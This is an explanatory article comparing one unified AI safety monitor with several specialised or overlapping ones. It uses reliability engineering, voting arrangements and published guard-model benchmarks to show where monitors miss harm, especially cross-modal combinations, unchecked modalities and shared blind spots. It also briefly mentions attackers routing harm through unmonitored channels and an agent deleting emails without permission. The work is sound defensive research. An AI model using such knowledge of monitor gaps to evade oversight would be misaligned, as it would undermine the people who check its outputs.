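# One unified safety monitor or several specialised ones: which design is safer for AI systems

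## Unified, divided and overlapping safety monitors

A safety monitor is a model or rule system that judges whether an input or output of an AI system is harmful. Developers also call it a guard or guardrail. Early monitors applied fixed rules, while most newer ones are language models trained to check content against a safety policy.

AI products now take in and produce text, images, audio and video, and their developers have to decide how to arrange the safety monitoring. One model can check everything, several models can each check a different modality (form of content), or several models can check the same content so that one may catch what another misses. Which arrangement is safer depends on how accurate each monitor is and on whether the monitors fail at the same times and on the same inputs, a factor that is easy to underrate.

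### What a monitor does and where it sits

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of a current monitor. The monitor receives the content and a set of policy guidelines, and returns a label (safe or unsafe), the categories of rule that the content breaks, and a written explanation. The surrounding software then selects a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists the usual responses: the operator can log the event, filter or change the content, flag the activity, or shut the system down.

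A monitor can sit in front of the protected model, behind it, or in both places. A monitor in front reads the user's request and can stop it before the model does any work, but it has to predict what the model would have produced. A monitor behind reads the actual answer, but its verdict may come too late, because many chatbots display their answers as they write them and the user may already have read the text. A separate monitor can check the answer as it is being written, but this requires running a second model repeatedly during each reply. *PGuard* (2026) addresses the same problem using signals from inside the protected model, which takes less computation but makes the monitor dependent on that model.

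Real products place monitors at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety documentation for an image generator, describes text classifiers that screen the request, image classifiers that screen input pictures, and a last check on the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, which covers a video generator, lists classifiers for prompts, frames of the output video, transcripts of its audio, and comments.

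### Measuring a monitor

Two error rates describe how well a monitor works. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content that it flags. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines both under their statistical names, false negative rate and false positive rate. Researchers often report other figures alongside or instead of these. Recall is the share of harmful content that the monitor catches, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low.

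For example, a monitor might check 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, and flag 170 of the harmful items and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its miss rate would be 30/200, or 15%, and its recall 85%. Its false-alarm rate would be 98/9,800, or 1%. Of its 268 flags, 170 would be correct, so its precision would be about 63% and its F1 score about 73%.

Precision and F1 depend on the share of harmful content in the data, even when the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. In the test set that Wu and colleagues built, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. The monitor in the example would score an F1 of about 92% on such a mix, with the same error rates. Harmful items are usually much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a high F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong there.

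Precision on its own can mislead even more. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents that operate computers, reports that Qwen3-Guard reached 100% precision with 10.8% recall on one benchmark. On another, ShieldGemma-27B reached 100% precision with 1.0% recall, so it raised no false alarms but missed 99% of the unsafe cases.

Scores also depend on which text the monitor checks. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers, and reasoning traces, the intermediate working that some models write before they answer. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on reasoning traces. PolyGuard-8B, one of the stronger models, had an F1 of 91% on prompts, 84% on final answers and 83% on traces.

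### Three designs

In the unified design, a single model checks text, images, audio and video, alone or in combination, and its verdict decides the outcome. OMNIGUARD and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) both work this way.

In a divided design, a sorter sends each part of the input to a specialised monitor, a model for one modality or one kind of harm. Text goes to a text monitor, images go to an image monitor and so on, and each monitor sends its result separately to the final decision. *AudioGuard* (2026) is a specialised monitor for audio that covers both the spoken words and the sound itself. If a post contains a caption and a picture, the sorter separates them, which matters when the harm lies in the combination. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the words "I want to fly" next to an image of a person standing on a rooftop, which are harmless separately but together suggest suicide.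 A strictly divided design has no monitor that can detect this kind of harm, known as cross-modal harm.

In an overlapping design, at least two monitors check every item, and a final step combines their verdicts. The monitors can be two copies of one model or two different models. Two copies will normally return the same verdict on the same input, so the second copy helps when a server crashes but hardly at all when the model fails to recognise something harmful. Two different models might disagree, which gives one a chance to catch what the other misses.

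### Why dividing the work adds no redundancy

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines redundancy as the existence of means beyond those that would be enough to perform the required function (quoted in Rausand's lecture slides, *System of Independent Components*). By this definition, a divided design has no redundancy, because each of the four specialised monitors is the only check on its own modality. If the image monitor stops working, no other monitor examines images. Redundancy requires overlap, so that more than one monitor checks the same modality.

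Reliability engineers call a structure "series" if every part has to work for the whole to work, and "parallel" if one working part is enough. The divided design is a series structure because the function "check everything" needs all four specialists, even though the block diagram shows them side by side, like four lines of defence. In Rausand's formulas, if the parts are independent and part i works with probability pᵢ, a series structure works with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and a parallel structure with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Adding parts lowers the first probability and raises the second.

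Conversely, redundant components can be mistaken for a chain that fails when any one link fails. *Concepts and Requirements*, a Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) summary of Rausand's textbook, shows three shutdown valves one behind another along a pipeline. The valves are redundant for stopping the flow, since any one of them can do it alone.

Most deployed systems mix division with overlap. In OpenAI's image generator, two classifiers divide the incoming content, with one checking written requests and the other checking input pictures. The check on the finished image overlaps with both, because it can block the image produced by a harmful request that they missed. This overlap is only partial, since the last check can't detect harm that lies in the request and leaves no visible trace in the image.

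Sending the same item through several detectors does not guarantee overlap either. Two monitors are redundant for a given harm only if each could catch it. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, a toolkit for AI agents that combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. If a jailbreak produces no code, the code scanner cannot catch it when the jailbreak detector misses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain. By that standard, four specialists that each catch a different harm form a single layer, because none can catch what another misses.

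### Voting notation

When two monitors check the same content, someone has to decide what happens if they disagree. Engineers who protect chemical plants and refineries have a notation for such rules. The label 2oo3, read "two out of three", means that two of three devices must vote for a shutdown before it happens. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains the common arrangements for safety instrumented systems, which shut a plant down when, for example, the pressure climbs too high. A device in such a system can fail dangerously, by failing to respond in an emergency, or spuriously, by stopping the plant for no reason. These failures correspond to a monitor's misses and false alarms.

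A single device is 1oo1. In 1oo2, either of two devices can trigger the shutdown, so protection is lost only if both fail dangerously. In 2oo2 both must agree, and in 2oo3 a majority must. The table gives each arrangement's probability of a miss when each monitor misses independently with probability *m*, alongside Kenexis's illustrative industrial figures.

| Arrangement | Miss probability | Kenexis: probability of dangerous failure | Kenexis: spurious shutdowns, relative to one device |
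|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *m* | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1oo2 | *m*² | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2*m* − *m*² | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2oo3 | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

The 2oo2 row shows that adding a second monitor makes the system less safe than one monitor alone if the gate blocks an item only when both flag it. This arrangement does reduce false alarms, but an AI developer should expect a smaller reduction than industrial systems get. Spurious sensor faults are mostly random breakdowns, which seldom affect two sensors at once, whereas a harmless item that looks harmful may well trigger both monitors.

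The 1oo2 row is also somewhat doubtful, because its more than twentyfold improvement is what would result if the two devices failed independently, with no allowance for faults that affect both at once. A hidden fault becomes steadily more likely between inspections. If its probability rises from zero to 6.6%, the average is 3.3%. The average of the squared probability, which is the chance that two independent devices are both faulty, is about 0.14%, and this matches the Kenexis figure.

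Ideally, the gate could tell which of two disagreeing monitors is right. In *The Hidden Gem of IEC 61508*, Schepers, Schwarzer and colleagues (2025) describe a smoke detector that comes close to this. Both channels normally have to detect smoke before the alarm sounds, but each channel also runs self-tests, and one that detects a fault in itself drops out and leaves the decision to the other. They call this arrangement 1oo2D, with the D for diagnostics. It does not work for a pair of analogue temperature sensors that report different values, because nothing reveals which value is wrong. Schepers and colleagues argue that in that case one alarm has to be enough to bring the system to a safe state. Two monitors that disagree about a picture are much more like the temperature sensors than the smoke detector.

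### The single point of failure

A common objection to a unified monitor is that it is a single point of failure, so one fault can leave all content unchecked. Four specialised monitors are safer in this one respect. Suppose that each monitor fails completely with probability 1%, independently of the others, and that each of the four specialists covers a quarter of the content. The exposure is the share of content that goes unchecked.

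The unified monitor has an expected exposure of 1% × 100%, or 1%. Each of the four specialists contributes 1% × 25%, or 0.25%, so their total is also 1%. The designs differ in how that exposure is distributed. The unified monitor leaves all content unchecked with probability 1% and otherwise checks everything. With the specialists, at least some content goes unchecked with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, about 3.9%, but all content goes unchecked only if all four fail at once, which has probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The last row of the table adds an overlapping design for comparison, in which two monitors each check everything and either can block.

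| Design | Expected exposure | Probability of some exposure | Probability of total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unified monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four specialists, a quarter each | 1% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Two monitors on all content (1oo2) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Dividing the monitor replaces a rare total outage with more frequent partial ones and leaves the average exposure unchanged. Which is safer depends on how harm grows with exposure. An operator who could survive an outage in one modality but not in all of them at once should prefer specialised monitors. If a single harmful item could do most of the damage, the probability of any exposure matters most, and it is about a quarter as high with the unified monitor. An attacker who can choose the modality also strengthens the case for the unified monitor, because they will send every request through whichever channel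 is open. Unlike division, the two overlapping monitors reduce the expected exposure, by a factor of 100.

All of this assumes that the monitors fail independently, and Rausand warns that the assumption "is not always realistic". In a second set of slides, *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the same root cause. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Four specialists from one company may share a host, a base model, a labelling policy and the team that updates them. If one in a hundred of each monitor's failures comes from a cause that makes all four fail (engineers call this fraction the beta factor), the probability of total exposure is about one in 10,000, some ten thousand times the figure in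 the table.

Shared causes of failure do not change the divided design's expected exposure, though. It stays at 1% even if the four specialists always fail together, because each still leaves its own quarter unchecked 1% of the time. The overlapping design's 0.01% assumes that its two monitors fail independently. If the second fails in half of the cases in which the first does, the figure rises to 0.5%, and the gain from overlap falls from hundredfold to twofold. The argument for overlap therefore depends on evidence about how often the monitors fail together, which is not needed to calculate the divided design's expected exposure.

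The example also treats failure as total, like a server going down. Monitors more often fail by running normally but misjudging particular inputs, and a model that misjudges an input once will usually misjudge it again. NTNU's summary calls this type of failure systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. For misses like these, the 1% in the example has to become a miss rate measured on harmful content, which may not be the same for a unified monitor and four specialists.

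## The case for one unified monitor

Supporters of unified monitors make four claims. One model can detect harm that arises only from a combination of modalities. It can apply the same policy to all content, so no content is left uncovered between two monitors. What it learns about harm in one modality helps it detect harm in others. The developer can also concentrate all training and testing on one system. Much of this case comes from researchers who build such monitors, including Zhu and colleagues, so it matters how well their own measurements support it.

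### Harm that separate monitors cannot detect

Zhu and colleagues give the example of "I want to fly" paired with a picture of a person on a rooftop. A text monitor has to allow the words, because people also write them about holidays and flying lessons. An image monitor has to allow the picture, or it would block many photographs of buildings. The final decision step therefore receives two "safe" verdicts, just as it would if the same words came with a picture of a glider, so no rule for combining the verdicts can distinguish the two cases. More accurate specialised monitors would not help, since the rooftop pair would pass even if each monitor were perfect on its own modality.

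This puts a floor under the miss rate of a strictly divided design. Suppose that a share *c* of harmful content is cross-modal, and that the specialists miss a share *s* of the rest. The divided design then misses *c* + (1 − *c*)*s* of all harmful content. A unified monitor that misses a share *x* of cross-modal harm and a share *u* of the rest misses *cx* + (1 − *c*)*u*. The unified monitor misses less if

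*c*(1 − *x*) > (1 − *c*)(*u* − *s*).

If 5% of harmful content is cross-modal and the unified monitor misses 60% of it, the left side is 2%. The unified monitor could then miss about 2.1 percentage points more of the ordinary harmful content than the specialists do and still miss no more harm overall. If it missed only 8% of cross-modal harm, that margin would rise to about 4.8 points. The argument therefore depends on how common cross-modal harm is and how much of it a unified monitor catches. Researchers have measured the catch rate on purpose-built test sets, but those sets contain cross-modal harm by design, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary traffic.

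A developer could also avoid the floor without a monitor for all four modalities. Specialists could pass descriptions, rather than just verdicts, to a final model that reads them together. That model would itself be a cross-modal monitor, though, and it could use only what the descriptions preserved. Alternatively, the developer could add one monitor that reads images and text jointly. The rooftop example shows only that some part of the system has to see the whole input, not that one model should do everything.

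### Joint input is not enough

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 8,187 image-text pairs. One pair, very close to the example above, combines a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Human annotators rated each image, each text and each pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. The researchers then gave the image and text together to 17 general-purpose models, the newest from 2025. When the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, the models were right about 90% of the time. When two safe parts made an unsafe pair, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. Some of those errors were "borderline" ratings, so the models may have rated fewer of these pairs fully safe than the error rate suggests.

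The error breakdown shows that a model can see both the image and the text and still misjudge the pair. In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had judged the image alone and the text alone correctly. Instructing models to assess the image, the text and the combination in turn raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8% to 54.4%, but it changed the scores of the stronger models by about a point or less.

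Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, found a similar weakness by reading the models' explanations. One test item pairs an image of banknotes coming out of a small machine with the caption "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. One model described the machine and the idiom correctly, but treated them as unrelated and labelled the item harmless. Across six open-weight models, at least 87.5% of the explanations gave an adequate account of the image and of the text, but only 52% to 76% explained why the combination was harmful. The researchers also showed models the same image with a harmful caption and then a harmless one. At best, models judged both versions correctly in 35% of these pairs.

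When vision-language models wrongly judge an unsafe image to be safe, they usually seem able to detect the hazard. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models made this error in 78 cases, and in 61 of them the model correctly answered a separate question about whether the hazard was there.

Training can close much of this gap. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied sets of images that are harmless individually, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, MiShield, on 2,294 labelled image sets and tested it on another 574.

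| Monitor or model | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 45.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield, Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 92.0% | 9.8% |

Given the same images, MiShield caught about twice as many harmful sets as the model from which Lv and colleagues trained it. OpenAI's service was probably at a disadvantage because it takes one image at a time, so each set had to be joined into a single picture. Joining the images cut GPT-5.4's catch rate from 75.6% to 58.5%. MiShield also had an advantage because the test came from the same dataset as its training examples. Even so, the low scores of two widely used moderation models suggest that a developer cannot assume a multimodal monitor it buys will catch harmful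 combinations of images.

### One policy and one system to maintain

OMNIGUARD receives its policy guidelines along with the content, and the same guidelines apply to every modality. If an operator adds a rule about a new kind of fraud, the rule should in principle cover a typed message, a screenshot and a voice note. With four specialised monitors, the operator has to update four policies and may have to retrain four models.

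Existing specialised monitors can have very different policies. According to the model descriptions in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, ShieldGemma checks text for four categories of harm and Llama Guard 3 for 14, while SafeLLaVA uses 20 categories for images and SafeWatch was trained on six for video. Other video models detect physical events such as fights and explosions. Such a model could easily miss a calm tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, because nothing violent happens on screen.

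Gaps can also open when a system converts one modality into another. Many audio pipelines transcribe speech and check only the transcript, which discards a hostile tone or a telling background noise. Many video pipelines check frames one at a time, which loses the order of events. Using a monitor for a task it wasn't designed for can leave a larger gap. Llama Guard 3 Vision monitors conversations about images. When Zhu and colleagues gave it pictures without a conversation, it labelled every one safe, so a developer who relied on it to screen uploaded pictures would have had no image monitoring.

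But a single written policy does not guarantee even treatment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models and found that refusals depended far more on the text of a request than on the image. These were chat models rather than monitors. Safety training for a monitor may correct the imbalance, but a developer would have to test for it. The labels in a unified monitor's training data also come from many datasets with different annotators and purposes. For video, Zhu and colleagues had to map several specialised collections onto one set of categories. Some operators may not want a single policy, since *GuardReasoner-Omni* notes that the right verdict on a borderline case can vary with the platform and the culture.

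One argument for a unified monitor is that the team has only one model to train, test and repair. A team with four monitors has to split its time and also check how they work together. Software engineers have long debated a similar question, whether to spend a budget on one good version of a program or on several. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor *GuardReasoner-Omni* compares the two approaches at equal cost, so for monitors this argument rests on plausibility.

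### How developers build a unified monitor

OMNIGUARD and GuardReasoner-Omni each come in versions with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both start from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model that already accepts text, images, video and audio, so the developers mainly have to teach it to apply a safety policy. Much of the work is preparing examples.

For OMNIGUARD, Zhu and colleagues collected public datasets with safety labels. To add more audio examples, they converted 10,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a text dataset, to speech. Larger "teacher" models then wrote a critique of each item. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images, video and image-text pairs, and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio. Each teacher received the content with its existing label and categories, and had to explain the label. This stops the teacher from changing a correct label, but the teacher will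 also write a justification for any label that is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues then trained all of the model's parameters in three passes over the data. The training objective, L = L_cls + L_cat + L_critique, adds three losses that penalise errors in the label, the categories and the text of the critique. Training with critiques raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality compared with training on labels alone. The critiques mattered more on the three cross-modal tests. Training with them raised accuracy on all three, whereas label-only training reduced it on the video-text and audio-text tests. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, as they do for benchmarks that contain only unsafe items, so the gains do not show whether false alarms also rose.

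Saha and colleagues have related evidence that models learn too little from labels alone. One detector trained on a set of harmful memes had an F1 of 80.8% on that set but only 47.3% and 49.8% on two others. They then rewarded models for identifying the evidence in each modality and connecting it, which improved F1 on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 2.5 points, a small gain compared with the detector's drop of more than 30 points.

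Zhu and colleagues report a training set of over 210,000 samples, although the counts in their data table add up to about 250,000. By those counts, text makes up 60% of the data, video 24%, audio 9% and single images 6%. Image-text pairs account for 2,240 samples, or 0.9%, and there are no video-text or audio-text pairs. The strongest argument for a unified monitor therefore concerns cross-modal harm, the kind on which this monitor had the least training. Zhu and colleagues say they had few cross-modal samples because little such data is public.

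*GuardReasoner-Omni* uses 181,000 samples and adds a second stage of training. Its monitor receives a user's request and the protected model's answer, and has to label both. The process runs as follows:

1. A teacher model writes out the reasoning that leads to the known labels. The developers used Qwen3.5-397B for text, images and video, and Mimo-v2.5 for audio.
2. A judge model checks whether the reasoning supports the labels and covers every harmful element. The teacher then corrects any faults. The developers discard samples that still fail their format and label checks after three attempts.
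3. Supervised training teaches the monitor to reproduce the reasoning and the labels.
4. The trained monitor answers each sample eight times. The developers keep only the samples on which it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
5. Reinforcement learning on these hard cases compares several answers to the same sample and makes the better ones more likely.

The selection in step 4 saves effort. If all eight answers are wrong, they earn the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. If all eight are right, the model has little left to learn about the verdict.

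In the last step, a correctly formatted answer earns half a point for each of its two labels that is correct. If both are correct and the answer is longer than 250 tokens (word fragments), the reward falls by 0.4 × tanh((L − 250)/250), where L is the length. For example, a fully correct answer of 500 tokens earns about 0.70. The penalty encourages brevity but always stays below 0.4, so a fully correct answer of any length earns more than 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an answer with one wrong label.

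For the 7-billion-parameter version, this stage raised average F1 by about one point, from 85.4% to 86.4% on requests and from 71.8% to 72.9% on answers. It also shortened the average output from 280 tokens to 177. Most of the monitor's skill therefore came from supervised training, and the clearest benefit of reinforcement learning was that each check needed less compute.

### What carries over between modalities

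To find out whether safety training in one modality helps in another, Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of OMNIGUARD, each without the data for one modality, and tested every version on all four modalities. In the table below, the "unseen" score for images comes from the version trained without image data, and the "seen" score averages the other three.

| Modality | F1: seen | F1: unseen | Accuracy: seen | Accuracy: unseen |
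|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Average as published | 81.8 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered F1 by 3.4 points for text, 1.5 for images and 2.3 for video, but raised it by half a point for audio. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the monitor learns a representation of harm that does not depend on the modality.

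The published F1 averages of 81.8 for seen modalities and 79.4 for unseen ones match the rows above them only if audio is left out, whereas the accuracy averages include it. With audio, the mean F1 falls to about 77.5 for seen modalities and 75.8 for unseen ones. This narrows the gap from 2.4 points to 1.7, so the correction does not weaken the claim about transfer, but performance is lower than the table suggests. The F1 and accuracy figures in the text row may also be swapped. That row gives an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 80.1, while the paper's main results give the full OMNIGUARD-7B an average text F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0. If the figures are swapped, the loss on unseen text would be 2.7 points of F1.

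Safety training seems to have improved the base model substantially, so the small gap is probably not due to the model already being good at the task. In the main results, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an average F1 of 56.3 on images before any safety training, compared with 76.8 here for the version of OMNIGUARD trained on everything except single images. Most of the improvement on images therefore seems to have come from training on other material, though that material included video. The comparison is rough because the two tables may not use the same averages. The full OMNIGUARD scores only about 75 on images in the main results, but the score for seen images here is 78.3.

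The audio result is harder to interpret as transfer. Its "seen" average includes the version trained without text, which scored poorly on one of the two audio tests, the spoken form of WildGuardMix. The written form of WildGuardMix supplied about 87,000 of OMNIGUARD's training samples, so removing text removed most of the monitor's training on the kind of sentence used in that test. This lowered the "seen" audio score below the "unseen" one.

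By the same reasoning, the test material was not wholly new to the version trained without audio, which had been trained on written WildGuardMix prompts and then tested on other prompts from the same source, in spoken form. The result shows that a monitor can recognise a harmful sentence in a new form. It is much weaker evidence that text training helps with harm conveyed by tone of voice or background sound, which has no equivalent sentence.

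Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of transfer in an earlier paper, also titled *OMNIGUARD*, about a different system. They looked for layers inside existing models where a sentence and its translation produce similar internal signals, and trained a small classifier on those signals. After training on about half of 73 languages, the classifier averaged 86% accuracy across 53 natural languages. Accuracy fell to 73% on 20 artificial encodings of English, which the underlying model represented much less consistently. Transfer thus seems to work best where the base model already represents two forms of a message similarly. They found similar alignment between images and captions and between speech and transcripts, but they built the image and audio classifiers on separate models. Their work supports the idea of shared representations, but it doesn't test a single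 monitor for text, images and audio.

### Shared blind spots

The same connection can spread mistakes. Suppose the annotators of a text dataset treated a certain kind of scam as harmless. A unified monitor would learn to pass the written scam and, if knowledge carries over as Zhu and colleagues report, would probably also pass a spoken version or a screenshot of it. Text makes up 60% of OMNIGUARD's training data, so an error there could spread widely. The teacher models could also introduce shared errors, since one of them wrote the critiques for images, video and image-text pairs.

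Dividing the work between specialised monitors does not by itself remove the blind spot. A separately trained audio monitor might catch the spoken scam, but only if it had learned from different examples. If it were trained on a spoken copy of the same text dataset, it would make the same error.

Safety training can also fail to generalise when a developer expects it to. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers used text alone to train an image generator to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The model refused requests that used the ordinary word, but it refused only 24% of those that used a rare expression for feet, and it could still draw them. The model was a generator with a deliberately simple safeguard, so the figure does not carry over to monitors such as OMNIGUARD. Still, the result shows that sharing one set of parameters does not guarantee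 that safety training in text will apply to images.

Zhu and colleagues measured how accuracy spreads between modalities, but not how errors spread. A direct test would be to add a known labelling error to the text data, retrain the monitor, and count how many of the corresponding images and recordings it misses.

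## The case for specialised monitors

Some researchers prefer several narrow monitors to one broad one. They argue that a general model may miss signals specific to one modality, such as a speaker's apparent age. They expect a fault in one module to stay in that module, whereas a labelling error in a unified monitor could spread to every modality. They also want to verify, update and replace each module without affecting the others. As with unified monitors, much of the evidence comes from people who build the systems they describe.

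### Signals that general models leave unused

A model that accepts audio doesn't necessarily use it well. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that images and sound can supply useful information that never reaches a model's answer. Having the model describe the input first improved its answers, most consistently for audio. *MCBench* (2026) found a related weakness in safety judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the kind of model Zhu and colleagues used to build OMNIGUARD, were more accurate when they read a description of a sound than when they received the sound itself. Two smaller models did worse with the description.

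Training data may be part of the reason. *ProGuard* (2025) criticises Llama Guard 3 Vision, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL, which all check both text and images, because their data and harm categories lean toward text. OMNIGUARD's training data also leans toward text.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models and unified monitors on more than 183,000 samples. The table shows how much harmful single-modality content two of the monitors caught.

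| Monitor | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD-7B | 86% | 93% | 95% | 26% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 97% | 99% | 8% |

Both monitors' training data included videos, but none from this source. On a more familiar video benchmark, their F1 scores were 85% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues also paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions worded like known jailbreaks. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged 74% of these pairs, which suggests that the wording outweighed the picture. OMNIGUARD-7B flagged only 3%, but it caught just 8% of cases where a safe text and a safe image were harmful together, compared with 73% for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B. Detecting such combinations is the main attraction of a unified monitor, so OMNIGUARD-7B's result considerably weakens the case for one.

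These tests show weaknesses in unified monitors but included no monitor built for a single modality, so they can't show that a specialist would do better. On text, the best-studied modality, *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports that the best specialists score only about half a point of F1 higher than its 3-billion-parameter unified model.

### AudioGuard: separating the sound from the words

Audio gives the strongest reason to expect a difference between the two designs, because a recording can be harmful in ways its words don't reveal. AudioGuard gives two practical reasons against using one large audio model as the judge. Such a model would need many recordings labelled for both sounds and meaning, which are expensive to produce. Different products also need different checks. A voice-cloning service mainly has to recognise voices that its users may not copy, while a voice-chat service mainly has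 to catch harmful things people say.

AudioGuard therefore analyses each recording along two paths. The first, SoundGuard, works directly on the sound wave, using a pretrained speaker-recognition network and a small classifier that scores cues including a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry. The second path, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a small language model trained to label text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm.

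Written rules then combine the scores. Each rule *r* lists a set of sound cues *S*ᵣ, a set of content risks *C*ᵣ, or both. If *s*ₖ is the score for sound cue *k*, *c*ₗ the score for content risk *l*, and τ the threshold for each, the rule applies when

*s*ₖ ≥ τₖ for every *k* in *S*ᵣ, and *c*ₗ ≥ τₗ for every *l* in *C*ᵣ.

A rule about gunfire can apply on its own, but a rule about a child's voice combined with sexual content applies only if both scores are high enough. The operator decides whether each rule blocks the recording or sends it for review, and can change the rules without retraining either path.

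This avoids part of the problem in the rooftop example, where each specialist returned only the verdict "safe". SoundGuard reports a child's voice even though it is harmless, so the final step can combine it with the words. Specialists that report what they detect instead of a verdict can help catch combined harms, but only if somebody has foreseen the combination and written a rule for it.

A compound rule also works only if both paths succeed. If each path detects its half of the harm 90% of the time, independently of the other, the rule catches only 81% of cases. Both paths receive the whole recording, but neither can detect the other's half of the harm, so AudioGuard has no redundancy in the sense of IEC 61508.

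The developers tested AudioGuard on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and on four outside test sets. Their benchmark contains 13,535 English recordings, including harmless ones with suspicious features, such as sirens in a film. It has separate sets for speech, sounds without speech, and realistic cases made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. An answer counts as correct only if the system gets both the sound label and the content label right.

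| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| ElevenLabs voices | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Four outside test sets, average | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |

The specialised monitors' advantage on speech comes almost entirely from identifying the voice. On judging the words alone, TextGuard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%. On the sound labels alone, SoundGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 only 35.7%. This supports the claim that general models neglect signals in the sound wave, but the test put those models at a disadvantage. They had to name the public figure who seemed to be speaking, and the developers marked their answers by exact text matching. A commercial model trained not to identify people by voice would have scored badly even if it could recognise the speaker. SoundGuard itself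 can recognise only the public figures on its list.

The advantage over Gemini 3 shrinks to about four points on the outside test sets. The developers also built AudioSafetyBench from harmful recordings that an ordinary transcript-only monitor missed, which favours a system that examines the sound.

Some of the published figures conflict. On the ElevenLabs set, AudioGuard's joint accuracy is 89.0%, but SoundGuard's accuracy on the sound labels alone is 79.0%. The joint score can't be higher than the sound-label score if both labels have to be right. This conflict doesn't affect the large gap on speech, but it makes the exact margins elsewhere uncertain.

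*AudioGuard* also reports what happened when the developers changed individual parts:

- **Thresholds.** Average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, and stayed above 80% at 0.3 and 0.7. It fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.
- **Speaker network.** A larger network raised accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 85.3% but lowered it on the other two sets, so the average fell by about a point.
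- **Transcription errors.** Training TextGuard on text that had passed through speech synthesis and back raised its accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%.
- **Background noise.** Added noise lowered accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%.

The swap of speaker networks shows that a developer can replace one module without changing the others. The result for transcription errors shows that separate modules do not always contain faults. TextGuard receives only the transcriber's output, so any errors in that output pass into TextGuard.

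The developers did not compare AudioGuard with a single audio model trained on the same recordings. They trained SoundGuard and TextGuard for this task but only prompted the general models. Training alone roughly doubled the catch rate of MiShield, the monitor for sets of images, so it could also explain much of AudioGuard's lead.

### RouteGuard: specialists for kinds of harm

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained single models on the same data as their specialists. Their system, RouteGuard, handles only text and divides the work by kind of harm. They argue that one model has to learn conflicting standards. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks the rules for agents even if nothing in the text is hateful, violent or a cyberattack.

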